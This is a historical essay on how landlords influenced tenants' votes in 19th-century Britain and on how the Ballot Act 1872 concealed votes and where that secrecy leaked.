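If votes were for sale, a party could have bought them directly from a landlord's workers, so its reason for going through the landlord is not obvious. The economists Jean-Marie Baland and James Robinson explain it with a model of a farm whose owner cannot see how hard people work.

In the model, a worker can work hard or slack. The landlord sees only the harvest, which is more likely to be good if the worker has worked hard. The worker has no savings, so the landlord cannot fine him. Instead, the landlord pays a wage after a good harvest, and after a bad one he pays nothing and dismisses the worker. Dismissal frightens the worker only if the job is better than what he could get elsewhere, so the landlord has to pay more than he would if he could watch him all day.

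Call the chance of a good harvest p if the man works hard and r if he slacks. Hard work costs him e in effort, he could earn u by working for himself, and he values a pound next year at δ pounds today. Leaving politics aside, the lowest wage that makes hard work worthwhile is

w = δu + e(1 − δr) / (p − r)

If p and r are close together, the harvest is weak evidence of effort and the wage has to be high. The worker's yearly surplus is his expected earnings minus both his effort and what he could earn on his own, or pw − e − u. Economists call this surplus a rent, but it is unrelated to the rent of a farm.

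The landlord pays this surplus to get the ploughing done. If he can see how the worker votes, he can also threaten to dismiss him for voting against instructions, so the same surplus secures both his labour and his vote. The landlord has to raise the wage somewhat, because a dismissed worker could sell his own vote and would therefore fear dismissal slightly less. Baland and Robinson show that controlling the vote pays when the worker values his surplus more than voting for the party he prefers, provided that parties will pay enough for votes.

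The same reasoning explains why the party prefers to deal with the landlord. Suppose that workers and independent smallholders favour the Left, landlords favour the Right, and the Right will pay more to win. The Left will pay up to £10 for a vote, and each left-leaning voter values voting for his own side at £5. The Right must then pay a smallholder £15 to match the Left's offer and compensate him for voting against his side. It can buy a worker's vote from his landlord for £10, because the landlord compares only the two offers and ignores the worker's preference. If the worker's surplus is large enough, the landlord can secure his obedience for less than £10 and keep the difference.

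In the model, landlords control votes because they are already employers. A broker with no employees could not compete, because he would have to pay each voter the full £15.

Land should therefore cost more where it comes with votes, as burgages did at Cockermouth. When the Reform Act abolished Newcastle's Yorkshire boroughs of Aldborough and Boroughbridge, he valued the loss at £200,000.

The model fits a farm worker better than an English tenant farmer, who paid rent to his landlord instead of earning a wage from him. Baland and Robinson developed it to explain rural Chile and tested it against election results there. But a tenant could also have a surplus if his rent was low or if no other land was available, as at Newark. Baland and Robinson also suggest that employers might have less control in towns because factory workers may earn a smaller surplus, can find other jobs more easily,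 and are harder to watch when they vote.

### When a dependent voter obeys

For a single voter, the argument comes down to one comparison. He votes as directed against his own wish when

q × L > v

where q is the chance that someone finds him out and punishes him, L is what he would then lose, and v is what it is worth to him to vote his own way. This compliance condition is a simplification. It leaves out bribes and gratitude, and it does not apply to a tenant who agrees with his landlord anyway.

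A tenant who would lose £20 if his landlord punished him, and who values voting as he likes at £5, will obey if punishment is certain. If the chance of punishment is one in ten, his expected loss is only £2, so he votes as he likes. He stops obeying once the chance falls below one in four.

Under open voting, a landlord could almost certainly find out how a tenant had voted, but he also had to be willing to punish disobedience. If he evicted only one disobedient tenant in ten, q was one in ten even though the poll book recorded every vote. A secret ballot lowers q by making votes harder to discover. Landlords' reluctance to punish also lowers q, and the Welsh evictions suggest that this effect could be large.

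### Wales after the election of 1868

The Welsh election of 1868 set Anglican landlords against tenants who mostly belonged to nonconformist chapels, and many of the tenants voted Liberal. Liberals later accused landlords in Carmarthenshire and Cardiganshire of evicting at least seventy tenants for doing so. A Liberal newspaper sent the journalist John Griffith to investigate, and he published 41 cases, naming the tenants and landlords. A Conservative newspaper then invited the landlords to reply.

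Cragoe compared the two sets of statements. The landlords gave these explanations:

| Landlord's explanation | Cases |
|---|---|
| Bad farming | 12 |
| The tenant had already arranged to leave | 8 |
| The tenant broke or refused a farm agreement | 5 |
| Other reasons, such as infirmity or the end of a lease | 5 |
| "Insolence" during the election | 5 |
| A denial without details | 3 |
| No knowledge of any eviction | 3 |

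He thinks only the five cases of "insolence" were close to political evictions and that the other explanations mostly fit normal estate management. Where a tenant pursued his complaint, the evidence tended to favour the landlord. John Davies, the minister who wanted £45, had received notices to quit in 1866 and 1868 before the final one in 1869. At arbitration, eight witnesses supported the landlord and one supported Davies. Liberals had also set up a fund to compensate the victims, which gave a man who was leaving anyway a reason to say he had been evicted for his vote.

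Still, Cragoe's lower figure relies heavily on the accused landlords' own accounts. A landlord could overlook bad farming for years, then object to it after an election. One neighbour wrote that a tenant's Liberal vote had acted "as a microscope", making his landlord suddenly notice small faults. Cragoe accepts that some landlords may have done this. Henry Richard, the MP who led the campaign, later admitted that the Liberals had no evidence that would convince a court, though he still thought the landlords morally guilty. Five is therefore a minimum for these 41 cases, which don't include others such as the eight tenants who were given notice on Earl Cawdor's Carmarthenshire estates and who had worked for the Liberals.

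The five "insolent" tenants had been on their farms or estates for between twenty and seventy years, and none was failing as a farmer. One broke a promise to vote Conservative and, according to his landlord, sneered at him. Another had tried to make the other tenants "dissatisfied". David Evans of Penwarfawn lost his farm although he had voted for neither side. His landlady, Mrs Brigstocke, complained that his family had been urging her other tenants to break their promises to the Conservative. She also blamed the family for anonymous letters, some of which threatened to burn down her house.

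Mrs Brigstocke did not evict another tenant who had voted Liberal. J. S. Harford, of the Falcondale estate in Cardiganshire, said that thirteen of his fourteen tenants had voted Liberal and only three had left. He said all three had told him before the election that they did not want to stay at a higher rent. Cragoe concludes that these landlords would tolerate a disobedient vote but not a tenant who campaigned against them. A secret ballot would not have protected Evans, because he was punished for what his family did in public.

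### Where control broke down

Eviction was expensive for the landlord as well. He lost a possibly good tenant, had to find another, and might never recover the arrears. He also risked his reputation. O'Gorman thinks that English landlords held back partly because other landowners disapproved of punishing tenants for their votes. When R. Lloyd Price, one of the landowners accused in Merioneth in 1859, tried to speak at the next election, the crowd shouted "screw" at him until he gave up.

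Eviction for any reason seems to have been fairly rare in Ireland in normal times. After 1855, outside a few bad periods, landlords evicted less than a quarter of one per cent of farm tenants a year. That does not prove the threat was weak, since landlords would also have had little reason to evict tenants if the threat had made them obey. Harford's estate is better evidence that the threat was weak, because almost all the tenants there disobeyed and most of them kept their farms.

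A landlord could also have rivals. In 1767 the Duke of Portland's friends challenged Sir James Lowther, who had bought Cockermouth, for one of Cumberland's two county seats. Lowther refused to share the seats and, because tenants were expected to vote with their landlord, disputed the duke's legal right to some of his estates, according to the University of Nottingham's *The Dukes of Portland and Newcastle*. Where two landowners were evenly matched, a few independent voters could decide the result.

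Crowds of non-voters could push a voter to defy his patron. If the tenant in the example expected obedience to cost him £18 in broken windows and lost friends, even certain eviction would not make him obey, because he would lose £20 by defying his landlord and £23 by obeying. But crowds did not always support independence. At East Retford in 1826, where Newcastle backed one of the candidates, a hired mob fought so violently that magistrates read the Riot Act twice.

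Landlords had the most trouble when they asked farmers to vote against their own livelihoods. In 1846 Newcastle's eldest son, the Earl of Lincoln, MP for South Nottinghamshire, supported the repeal of the Corn Laws, the taxes on imported grain that kept prices high. He had to fight a by-election, and his father publicly urged the voters to reject him. In a letter in the University of Nottingham's *Politics of the 4th Duke of Newcastle*, Lincoln wrote that Lord Howe was the only peer who heartily supported him, and that he feared even Howe's tenants would not vote as their landlord wished. He lost by 1,736 votes to 1,049. The poll book recorded who voted against him, but not whether they did so to follow his father's wishes or to protect the price of corn.

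## Whether dependent voters were coerced or willing

A tenant who feared his landlord and a tenant who agreed with him looked the same in a poll book. The difference matters because a secret ballot frees only voters who want to vote differently from their patron. A frightened Liberal on a Conservative estate could start voting Liberal, but a neighbour who had always been a Conservative would vote as before, and so would a digital mind built to agree with its creator.

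The Ballot Act of 1872 could change many votes if most voters on the estates had been following their landlords out of fear, but few if they had been doing so out of loyalty, however well the Act hid their votes.

### Moore's deference communities

The best-known account of the loyal tenant is *The Politics of Deference* (1976), by the historian D. C. Moore. He thought the countryside consisted largely of what he called deference communities, each ranked from a great landowner down to the smaller farmers. Fisher (1983) explains in *The Limits of Deference* that Moore treated these communities as the basic units of mid-century politics. According to Davis (1976), in *The Mid-Nineteenth Century Electoral Structure*, Moore believed that a fairly small number of leaders held the opinions that counted, and that most electors simply registered those opinions with their votes.

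Moore's main evidence came from the poll books of three counties, Cambridgeshire, Huntingdonshire and Northamptonshire, before and after the Reform Act of 1832. He looked for groups of men who voted as a bloc. Kenyon noted in *The Party's over?* (1976), a rather exasperated review, that a man cared more about whom he voted with than whom he voted for. Pack objects that the three counties were not typical.

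Moore also argued that printers could not have published poll books if the votes in them had offended people's ideas of how electors should behave. Pack replies that nobody would have paid for a book which only confirmed that tenants had followed their landlords. Printers did publish poll books after upsets, such as when the patron at Malton in Yorkshire lost a seat in 1807.

Canvassers could often predict a result, and Moore took this as a sign that they were counting blocs. Pack doubts it, because an agent who knew where the blocs were could have asked a few leaders instead of visiting everybody. An 1851 by-election in South Nottinghamshire supports Pack. William Barrow, the tenant farmers' candidate, beat Lord Newark, the son of a great landowner. Fisher's notes show that in one district Barrow's canvassers counted 196 certain votes and 30 probable ones, and he received 230. Canvassers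 could therefore forecast an election accurately even when landlords could not rely on their tenants.

Davis thought some of Moore's evidence was thin. Moore claimed that the reasons voters gave canvassers had nothing to do with political issues, and cited one canvassing book, from Cullompton in Devon. Davis supposed that Moore had others in mind. Kenyon objected, more basically, that he could not tell whether Moore meant deference given freely or deference that a landlord could compel.

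### Why a bloc vote fits fear and agreement

The Duke of Leeds died during the West Riding election of 1841, and nobody knew how his tenants would vote. The story goes that a farmer then arrived at market and announced, "we have got our orders at last, we are all to be yellows". Pack tells this as an example of the old stereotype of tenants voting on orders. Even if it is true, we cannot tell from it whether the farmer obeyed out of fear, out of fondness for the family, or because he did not much care which colour won.

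Suppose twenty tenants of a Conservative landlord all vote Conservative. They might be Liberals afraid of losing their farms, or they might want a high price for corn, as he does. He might have let his farms only to Conservatives, or adopted his tenants' opinions to keep their goodwill. The historian Norman Gash thought that if anyone was coerced in 1831, it was the landlords, who had to go along with public enthusiasm for reform. The poll book would record twenty Conservative votes in every case. Under a secret ballot, the frightened tenants could all vote Liberal, while the others would have no reason to change.

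The South Nottinghamshire by-election shows how misleading a recorded vote could be. The Mark Lane Express, a farming newspaper, reported that farmers had hidden in hay and straw stacks but were dragged out, taken to the poll and made to vote against their wishes. The paper may have exaggerated, but if the report is right, those farmers' votes would look the same in the poll book as the votes of willing tenants.

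A landlord could be both kind and threatening in a single conversation. Anne Lister, of Shibden Hall near Halifax, controlled about fifty electors and wrote about some of them in her diary, which Pack quotes. In 1835 a tenant called Snowden told her that he had promised the Liberals not to vote. She told him he could keep his farm, since she would not turn out an old tenant over his vote. But she said that she would not accept a new tenant who refused her his vote, and that she must now consider Snowden a new tenant. He promised to vote her way, and she ordered him some beer before leaving.

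Three years earlier Lister had asked John Bottomley for his vote, and he promised it even though others had threatened to stop employing him. She wrote that he knew and cared nothing about politics and simply liked to please somebody he knew. She had an interest in believing this. But if she was right, he cared almost nothing about voting his own way, so under the compliance condition very little pressure would have moved him. He was neither loyal to her party nor, in any strong sense, coerced.

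### The evidence for coercion

Elizabeth Lawrence's tenants at Ripon offer better evidence of fear than most dependent voters do, because they voted both before and after she punished them. Lawrence, probably the richest woman in Britain, had no vote but had long controlled both of Ripon's seats. In 1832 her candidates lost. Eight and a half months later she gave all her tenants notice to quit, including those who had no vote. She eventually evicted about nine, all of whom had voted against her. In the 1835 election all her voting tenants supported her side, and her candidates won.

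The notices seem to have frightened the tenants who stayed. But if those nine were the only tenants who had opposed her, replacing them could have been enough to make the estate unanimous. She also gave generously to local charities, refused to buy from opponents, and built cow-houses that qualified about fifteen new voters. A secret ballot would have made both fear and replacement harder to use, because she would not have known whom to evict. Much of the story comes from a Liberal witness, though Pack notes that the witness described fairly limited misconduct despite having a reason to exaggerate.

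Evictions like these were rare, with only one in the four northern counties between 1760 and 1832. Landlords also had milder penalties, which left less evidence. A witness from Cheshire told a parliamentary committee in the late 1860s that no Conservative landlord would dare to turn out a tenant for his vote. Instead, the agent would mention how much the tenant's vote would please the landlord, and hint that a disobedient tenant might find it harder to get small repairs, new gates or extra time to pay his rent. A tenant who did not feel strongly about the election might well vote as asked to keep these favours.

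### O'Gorman's bargain

Frank O'Gorman, the historian who produced many of the estimates of the unreformed electorate, thinks that patrons had to earn their influence. They gave to charity, lowered rents in bad years, found people jobs and listened to complaints, and in return expected support at elections. ECPPEC's *Canvassing* quotes his description of the canvass as the "critical point of contact" between voters and the electoral system. Candidates themselves usually canvassed at least once in a campaign, which suggests that patrons could not simply order people how to vote.

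Patrons who became less generous could lose their seats. The Duke of Marlborough's family had traditionally employed about a hundred local people as servants at Blenheim, but after this stopped, the family lost one of the two seats at nearby New Woodstock in 1820. The Marquess of Stafford lost both seats at Newcastle-under-Lyme in 1812 after rents there went up. At Bodmin, John Wilson Croker found in 1820 that the corporation had picked its own patrons, one after another, and that the patron was "rather their agent than their master".

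The best sign of a bargain in the poll books is the split vote. Many people believed that an elector with two votes owed his patron only one and could use the other as he liked. Lord Althorp told the Commons in 1831 that everyone who had fought a county election knew that private and personal considerations affected the second vote.

In the Malton election of 1807, Earl Fitzwilliam was the patron, and 438 of the 500 electors rented from him or from one of his tenants. Pack gives the votes of 213 who rented on Fitzwilliam's property, owned no freehold and had no other landlord. Of these, 101 voted for both of the earl's candidates, 84 split their votes, 15 gave both votes to the other side and 13 did not vote. Fewer than half gave him both votes, but 87% gave him at least one. Electors who also owned freeholds voted in much the same way. If fear had been the main reason for obeying, men with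 their own property should have defied him more often, although they too had something to lose.

Fitzwilliam had been a poor patron. He rarely visited, had ended the traditional election ball and had charged for soup at his soup kitchen during the shortages of 1799–1801. His steward was unpopular. One of his opponents, Isaac Leatham, had supplied barley to bring down market prices.

After losing a seat at Malton, Earl Fitzwilliam sent out eviction notices, raised the tolls on the River Derwent for some users and took his trade away from opponents. He also petitioned against the result, and his candidate won the new election in 1808. Fitzwilliam then withdrew the notices of most of those who had voted for the winner. He brought back the customary gifts but kept a rent increase of 25%. He and his tenants had a bargain, but he could evict them. The town did not poll again until 1874, so there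 are no votes from the intervening years to help show whether the tenants had forgiven Fitzwilliam or learned not to cross him.

The gap in the evidence from Malton is part of a wider problem. A constituency produced a poll book only if it held a poll, and one under a patron's complete control did not. At Thirsk, where the Frankland family owned nearly all the burgages, the first poll was in 1868. Poll books therefore over-represent places where voters had some choice, which biases the evidence towards O'Gorman's view. T. J. Nossiter, who studied the north-east of England, allowed for influence, money and issues together. Pack finds this a useful way to organise evidence, but it does not show which of the three moved a particular voter, and several could move him at once.

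O'Gorman's account seems the most convincing for boroughs with an active opposition, because it explains both the gifts and the split votes. It is less convincing for a farmer with one landlord, a yearly tenancy and nowhere else to go. In 1851 a tenant farmer, without mentioning gifts of soup or barley, said that once the landlord had made his choice known and his steward and lawyer had canvassed the tenants, "we quite understand which way we are expected to go".

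### Following voters from one election to the next

About 1,750 poll books survive for England and Wales between 1694 and 1872, according to a 1967 Spectator review of the historian John Vincent's work on them. Historians can learn little from a name and a vote unless they link them to other records, and they can learn more by following the same men through several elections.

In *Victorian Voting*, Dewan, Meriläinen and Tukiainen (2019) linked votes to occupations using poll books from Guildford for 1832–65, Sandwich for 1832–68 and the Ashford part of East Kent for 1852–68. They had 10,445 observations, one for each time a man voted. They divided the voters into middle and working class and asked how each class's voting had changed by the 1865 election, two years before Parliament gave the vote to many more working men and seven years before the Ballot Act.

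Their simplest calculation gives these figures:

| | Before 1865 | 1865 and after |
|---|---|---|
| Middle class, split between the parties | 17.9% | 6.7% |
| Working class, split between the parties | 23.5% | 7.9% |
| Middle class, Liberal | 47.2% | 53.0% |
| Working class, Liberal | 41.0% | 56.9% |

Middle-class and working-class voters both became less likely to split their votes, but the fall was 4.4 percentage points larger among working-class voters. Working-class support for the Liberals also rose by 10.1 points more than middle-class support did. Comparing the two changes removes the effect of anything that influenced both classes equally, such as a popular Liberal candidate. Dewan and colleagues also compared each voter's choices across elections, and their main conclusions held. They think voters were starting to choose between parties and programmes instead of individual candidates.

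Pyykönen (2025) repeated the analysis with many more poll books in a master's thesis, *Origins of Party Alignment in England*. He also found an extra fall in splitting among working-class voters, but it was 1.5 points, about a third of the original estimate. These voters had been more Liberal than the middle class even before 1865. He suspects that Sandwich, which supplied over 62% of the original observations, distorted the first result. The finding that splitting fell more among working-class voters therefore looks fairly secure, but the size of the extra fall is uncertain.

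Voters changed their behaviour while anyone could still look up how they had voted. This timing matters most for the question of influence, because it counts against the view that electors only ever did as their landlords told them.

But neither study matches voters to their landlords or employers, so the figures would look the same whether workers made up their own minds or followed an employer who became a Liberal. Changing sides doesn't prove independence either. Earlier research on Sandwich, which Dewan and colleagues cite, found that voters there often switched parties and concluded that candidates were buying many of their votes.

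A better test would follow an estate whose owner died or changed party. If the tenants then changed their votes too, the landlord clearly had influence, though it might still have come from loyalty. Separating loyalty from fear would require hiding the votes and seeing which ones changed, so the elections after 1872 are especially useful evidence.

### The radicals' case for secrecy

In his *Plan of Parliamentary Reform* (1817), Jeremy Bentham distinguished good influence, which one understanding has on another, from bad influence, which one will has on another. A landlord who convinces his tenant that a candidate is honest has changed the tenant's mind. If the landlord threatens eviction instead, the tenant keeps his opinion of the candidate but votes against it. Bentham wanted secret voting because it would make landlords' threats much less useful while leaving them free to persuade.

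In his *History of British India* (1817), Bentham's ally James Mill distinguished a voter's own interests from those that other people create through their power to help or hurt him. He favored secret voting where the voter's own interests would lead him to vote well but other people's power would lead him astray, and public voting where the voter's own interests were the danger. Mill thought that landlords and other powerful people were the danger in parliamentary elections, and he argued for the secret ballot at length in the *Westminster Review* in 1830.

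In an essay published in 1824, the year after he died, the economist David Ricardo called it a mockery to tell a man that he may vote for either candidate when voting for one of them would ruin him. In his view, such a vote really belonged to the landlord, because it served the landlord's interest. By this reasoning, when Parliament gave the vote to £50 tenants in 1832, it gave many landlords extra votes. Ricardo knew the system well because he had bought his own seat at Portarlington, an Irish pocket borough with about a dozen electors. But his argument does not cover every tenant, since a man who agreed with his landlord, or who would have defied him if he had cared enough, still had a vote of his own.

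George Grote, a banker who later wrote a famous history of Greece, took the radicals' case to the Commons. He proposed the secret ballot almost every year between 1833 and 1839 and lost every time. Grote argued that an election should collect the electors' own opinions, and that a frightened man's vote recorded somebody else's.

### Property's influence and the vote as a trust

Many of the ballot's opponents did not accept that landlords' influence was an abuse. In the reform debates of March 1831, Lord Palmerston defended influence that came from a landowner's good conduct and his neighbours' respect. Lord John Russell said that a landowner who lived on his estate, helped the poor and did his public duties was bound to affect how people voted.

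A tenant who felt this kind of respect could still vote for his landlord's candidate in secret, so respect was a weak reason for keeping votes public. Patrons had a better reason if O'Gorman is right that they were exchanging favours for votes. Once voting was secret, a landlord who kept rents low to win support could no longer check how his tenants had voted, and he might raise their rents. Secrecy could therefore leave even a tenant who had been content with the arrangement worse off.

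John Stuart Mill, James Mill's son, opposed the ballot for different reasons. He had supported it as a young man but changed his mind in the 1850s, explaining why in *Thoughts on Parliamentary Reform* (1859) and *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861). He argued that a vote gives a person power over other people, and that nobody can have a moral right to such power for his own benefit. The elector therefore holds his vote in trust for the public, and it has "no more to do with his personal wishes than the verdict of a juryman". Mill asked why anyone should blame an elector for selling his vote if it belonged to him like his coat.

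Mill thought that a voter uses power on other people's behalf, so those people should be able to see how he uses it. He feared that a man voting in secret would vote for his own profit, for his class or out of a private grudge. If his neighbours could see his vote, he would at least need a reason he was not ashamed of. Mill thought the problem would remain even if everyone could vote, because an individual's interests can still conflict with the community's.

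Mill applied his father's test but got the opposite answer because he thought the facts had changed. He accepted that thirty years earlier the main danger had been coercion by landlords, employers and customers, but by 1861 he believed that voters' own selfishness did more harm. He had no count of coerced votes to support this belief.

Mill's judgement has some support. The changes of 1865 suggest that borough electors were making political choices under open voting, and Cragoe's study of the Welsh evictions found few clear cases of landlords punishing a vote. But the lack of punishment doesn't prove that tenants voted freely, because a landlord has no reason to punish tenants who obey him, and in 1868 many Welsh tenants clearly believed they were in danger. Mill may well have been right about a prosperous merchant but wrong about a farmer in Cardiganshire, who should have had a secret ballot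 by Mill's own test.

His argument also has a problem that better facts would not fix. If the elector holds his vote in trust for the community, the people who ought to watch him include labourers, women and everyone else without a vote. Crowds of them sometimes did watch, to great effect, but his landlord could watch too, and had more power over him than most of them did. A man who votes in public answers mainly to whoever can hurt him most, who may not be one of the people he holds the vote for. On a large estate, open voting could therefore make voters accountable to the landlord's agent instead of to the public opinion Mill had in mind.

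### Brennan, Pettit and Lever

The economist Geoffrey Brennan and the philosopher Philip Pettit revived the case for open voting in *Unveiling the Vote* (1990). They point out that one vote among many thousands almost never decides an election, so a voter loses almost nothing by choosing carelessly or selfishly. Under a secret ballot, nobody will ask him about his choice either. If other people could find out how he voted, he would want to be able to justify his choice to them, because most of us care what our neighbours think. Brennan and Pettit expect this to push voters towards choices they can defend as good for everyone.

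They accept that secrecy is necessary where bribery or intimidation is a serious threat. They think the threat is smaller in a large modern electorate, where a single vote is worth so little that few people would bother to buy or extort it. That is reasonable for one isolated voter, but Lawrence had 110 tenants in an electorate of 383, and an employer with thousands of workers might still find their votes worth having. A vote that a person can defend is also not always one that his neighbours will like. In a town where nearly everyone supports one party, a vote for that party is the easiest to explain.

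Annabelle Lever, a political philosopher, answers Mill in *Mill and the Secret Ballot* (2007), and much of her argument also applies to Brennan and Pettit. She thinks Mill separates public duties from private interests too sharply, and expects ordinary voters to be accountable in a way that only their representatives should be. An MP should have to explain his votes because he makes laws for other people. A citizen has far less power and may reasonably differ from his neighbours in his beliefs and interests. In a democracy, he should be able to act on his own judgement without first satisfying them.

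Lever argues that secrecy is more than a precaution against bribes and threats. On her view, a tenant who sincerely agreed with his landlord and would have voted the same way in public still had good reason to want a secret ballot, because how he voted was none of his landlord's business.

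## How the Ballot Act 1872 hid the vote, and where secrecy leaked

The Ballot Act was meant to keep a landlord from learning which tenants had voted against him, though he remained as free as before to evict a tenant or raise his rent. In the compliance condition, the Act lowered q, the chance that somebody would identify and punish a disobedient voter.

### From Australia to Westminster

The Australian colonies of Victoria and South Australia adopted secret voting in 1856. France and the United States already used paper ballots, but voters there often had to sign them or use papers supplied by the candidates, so a party agent could recognise his party's paper on its way to the box. Under the Australian method, the government printed one official paper listing all the candidates, and the voter marked it in private.

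The Australian colonies disagreed about whether anyone should be able to trace a vote afterwards. South Australia, Queensland and Tasmania made tracing impossible, according to *Manner of Voting at UK Elections* (2025), a research paper from a review of electoral law. Victoria kept a link between each voter and his ballot paper so that a court could find and remove a fraudulent vote.

Britain's general election of 1868 produced some especially bad cases of corruption. A committee of MPs investigated and gave secret voting lukewarm support, and Manchester and Stafford tried it in local elections in 1869. The prime minister, William Gladstone, wanted the radical John Bright in his government, and Bright had campaigned for the secret ballot for years. Gladstone had once called it "trash", and one opponent in the debates called him "a new convert". PoliticsHome's *Secrets of the ballot box* quotes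 him admitting to a "lingering reluctance" while his bill went through the Commons.

The House of Lords rejected the bill in 1871, as Lexden recounts in *150th anniversary ballot act*. When it came back in 1872, the peers passed it with amendments that added a way to trace votes, made secrecy optional, and set the Act to expire in 1880. W. E. Forster, the minister in charge, complained that they had rewritten in an hour or two a bill that had taken the Commons twelve days in committee that year.

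Benjamin Disraeli, the Conservative leader, said the country had never asked for the ballot and that fewer than a quarter of MPs had pledged to support it. Gladstone answered with a list of Conservatives who had recently won seats while promising to vote for it. Disraeli was probably right that there was no great popular movement, but Gladstone's list suggests candidates thought opposing the ballot would lose them votes, at least in some places.

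The two Houses then bargained, and the Commons accepted tracing with safeguards. On 8 July the Lords gave up optional secrecy by 157 votes to 138 but insisted on the expiry date by 117 to 58. The bill became law on 18 July, and Parliament kept renewing the Act after 1880.

### How the procedure worked

Section 2 of the Act required the voter to mark his paper "secretly" and fold it "to conceal his vote", as quoted in Irish Legal News' *Irish Legal Heritage*. Each stage of the procedure hid a particular piece of information from a landlord or his agent.

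| What happened | What a landlord could no longer learn |
|---|---|
| Officials supplied identical papers listing every candidate | Which side's paper a tenant was carrying |
| A clerk stamped the paper with an official mark and handed it over inside the station | Whether a tenant had used a paper that the landlord had filled in beforehand |
| The clerk wrote the voter's register number on the counterfoil, a stub that stayed in the book, and ticked his name on the register | Which numbered paper belonged to which voter |
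| The voter marked the paper in a screened compartment | Where he put his cross |
| He folded it and put it in a closed box in front of the presiding officer | How he had voted, as he crossed the room |
| Officials mixed the papers from all the boxes before counting | How each village had voted |
| They counted with the papers face up | The numbers on the backs, which matched the counterfoils |
| They rejected any paper with writing that could identify the voter | Whether a tenant had cast the vote he had promised, by looking for his initials or an agreed sign |
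| They sealed the counterfoils and the papers in separate packets | The link between a name and a vote, after the election |

Offaly History's *The first elections by secret ballot in Kings County Offaly* (2025) reports that an Irish newspaper compared the screen to a Punch and Judy booth. Ireland later kept the system almost unchanged, and a 1923 Act in the Irish Statute Book describes the same numbered paper, counterfoil, official mark and fold.

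The candidates' agents could still attend the poll and the count, so the Act also imposed a duty of secrecy on them and on the officials. They were forbidden to reveal before the poll closed who had voted, try to see how anyone was voting, or pass on what they learned at the count. Nobody was allowed to interfere with a voter while he marked his paper, or persuade him to display it afterwards. The penalty was up to six months in prison.

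A landlord could still watch from the street to see which tenants went to vote, and he would learn the total for the whole constituency. He could also ask his tenants how they had voted, but a tenant who had voted against him could now lie about it.

### Pontefract, 15 August 1872

The first parliamentary election under the Act took place in Pontefract, Yorkshire, four weeks after the Act became law. Hugh Childers, the town's Liberal MP, had joined the government and by the rules of the time had to stand for election again. He was used to the new method, because voters in Victoria had elected him by secret ballot when he lived there.

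Of 1,941 registered electors, 1,236 (64%) voted, and Childers won by 658 votes to 578. Rix reports in *‘Watched with considerable curiosity’* that very few voters spoiled their papers. The mayor announced the result four hours after the poll closed, although one outlying district was late with its boxes. Election agents from all over the country had come to watch. They saw little drunkenness and no disorder, though some thought bribery would still be possible.

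The writ ordering the election came only three weeks after the Act passed, so officials had little time to prepare. At one station, the boards between compartments fitted so badly that voters could see each other through the gaps. Party workers coached confused voters on how to mark their papers. Three elderly men who had forgotten their spectacles had to vote by the procedure for the blind.

A more serious problem was that 199 of the voters in Britain's first secret ballot, or 16%, could not read. Each had to make a declaration. The officials then cleared the room of other voters and policemen, and he told them his choice aloud so that they could have his paper marked.

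### Votes that a court could trace

The number on the back of a ballot paper let a court correct certain frauds. If a stranger had already voted in the name of John Smith when the real Smith arrived, the presiding officer gave Smith a "tendered" paper and kept it out of the count. If a candidate later challenged the result, the judges could look up Smith's register number on the counterfoils and find the number of the paper the stranger had used. They could then remove the stranger's vote and count Smith's. Lawyers called this a scrutiny.

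Even some strong supporters of the ballot wanted to keep scrutinies. Edward Leatham, a Liberal MP, told the Commons that in a fifth of the recent cases where a member had lost his seat on petition, a scrutiny or the threat of one had decided who got it (Hansard). If votes were untraceable, judges who found enough fraud could only order a new election, which would give the cheats another chance to win.

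The safeguards made the numbers nearly useless to a landlord. He would have needed both the sealed counterfoils and the sealed ballot papers, which officials kept apart and destroyed after a year. A court could order officials to open the packets for a legal case, but it was not to reveal anyone's vote until it had ruled that vote invalid. The Home Secretary, Chuter Ede, described much the same rules to the Commons (Hansard, 1951).

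The House of Commons could also order officials to open the packets without a court case. A dockyard worker had more reason to worry about this than a farmer, because he worked for the government, which usually had a majority in the Commons. *Manner of Voting at UK Elections* found no evidence that the House had ever used the power.

Ireland inherited this system and abandoned it in 1972. The Irish constitution requires voting "by secret ballot", and in *McMahon v Attorney General* a bare majority of the Supreme Court held that a vote that a judge could trace was not secret. "Limited secrecy is not secrecy: it is something less than secrecy," wrote the Chief Justice, Cearbhall Ó Dálaigh. The dissenting judges thought complete secrecy protected impostors as well as honest voters. Clerks stopped writing the voter's number on the counterfoil, but Irish ballot papers still have serial numbers,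 which help to detect forgeries, according to the Irish parliament, the Oireachtas (2002).

Irish officials can ask a voter for identification or an oath, but if two people still manage to vote under one name, both votes count, because since the change nobody can tell which paper to remove.

After the 2005 election, observers from the Organisation for Security and Co-operation in Europe suggested that Britain consider ending the tracing of ballots to voters. Britain kept ballots traceable, but in 2006 Parliament replaced the counterfoils with a separate list that matches voters' numbers to ballot numbers, which officials seal when the poll closes. The British compromise was probably good enough for a tenant in 1872, since his landlord had no power to order a trace. It gives less protection to a voter whose patron controls the courts or the people who keep the packets.

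### Voters who could not read

Disraeli thought the bill defeated its own purpose because it left illiterate voters, who were the poorest and the easiest to bully, without the protection it gave everyone else. One in five men who married in England could not sign the register, so he assumed that one elector in five was illiterate.

Gladstone replied that many men who married had no vote, and that reading a candidate's name was easier than writing one's own. He guessed the true figure was nearer one in twenty. At Pontefract, Disraeli's estimate proved much closer, though the mayor thought the town had more illiterate voters than most.

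The law tried to limit who would hear an illiterate man's vote, but the candidates' agents could be in the room when he gave it, and they might work for his landlord. Agents faced six months in prison if they revealed his vote, but a tenant had to trust that this would stop them from dropping a hint in private, which would be very hard to prove.

A literate man who had sold his vote could also declare himself illiterate and name the candidate in front of the buyer's agent. The Conservative Sir Michael Hicks-Beach predicted that corrupt towns would have an extraordinary number of illiterate electors. The Commons wanted voters who claimed to be illiterate to make the declaration before a magistrate, which would have made pretending more trouble. The Lords voted 88 to 57 to insist on the presiding officer instead, because a working man might otherwise lose half a day's pay seeing the magistrate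 and another half-day's pay voting. A rule strict enough to deter pretenders would also have kept some honest labourers from voting.

Schooling eventually reduced this leak more than any election law did, because fewer voters needed help marking their ballot papers. In 1933 Parliament let blind voters have a companion mark the paper, so that they could choose who would know their vote. But a companion can also be the person applying the pressure. The Ballot Secrecy Act 2023, in force since May 2024, therefore made it an offence to go into a polling booth with another voter, or stand near it, in order to influence their vote.

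### Villages that voted together

History Today reports that after 1872 some landlords punished whole villages that had failed to support their candidate, which did not require knowing how any one tenant had voted. Officials mixed the ballots from different boxes before counting the votes, so a landlord should not have been able to learn a village's total. Landlords may have relied on gossip and canvassing, or on an agent who watched closely as the officials emptied the boxes.

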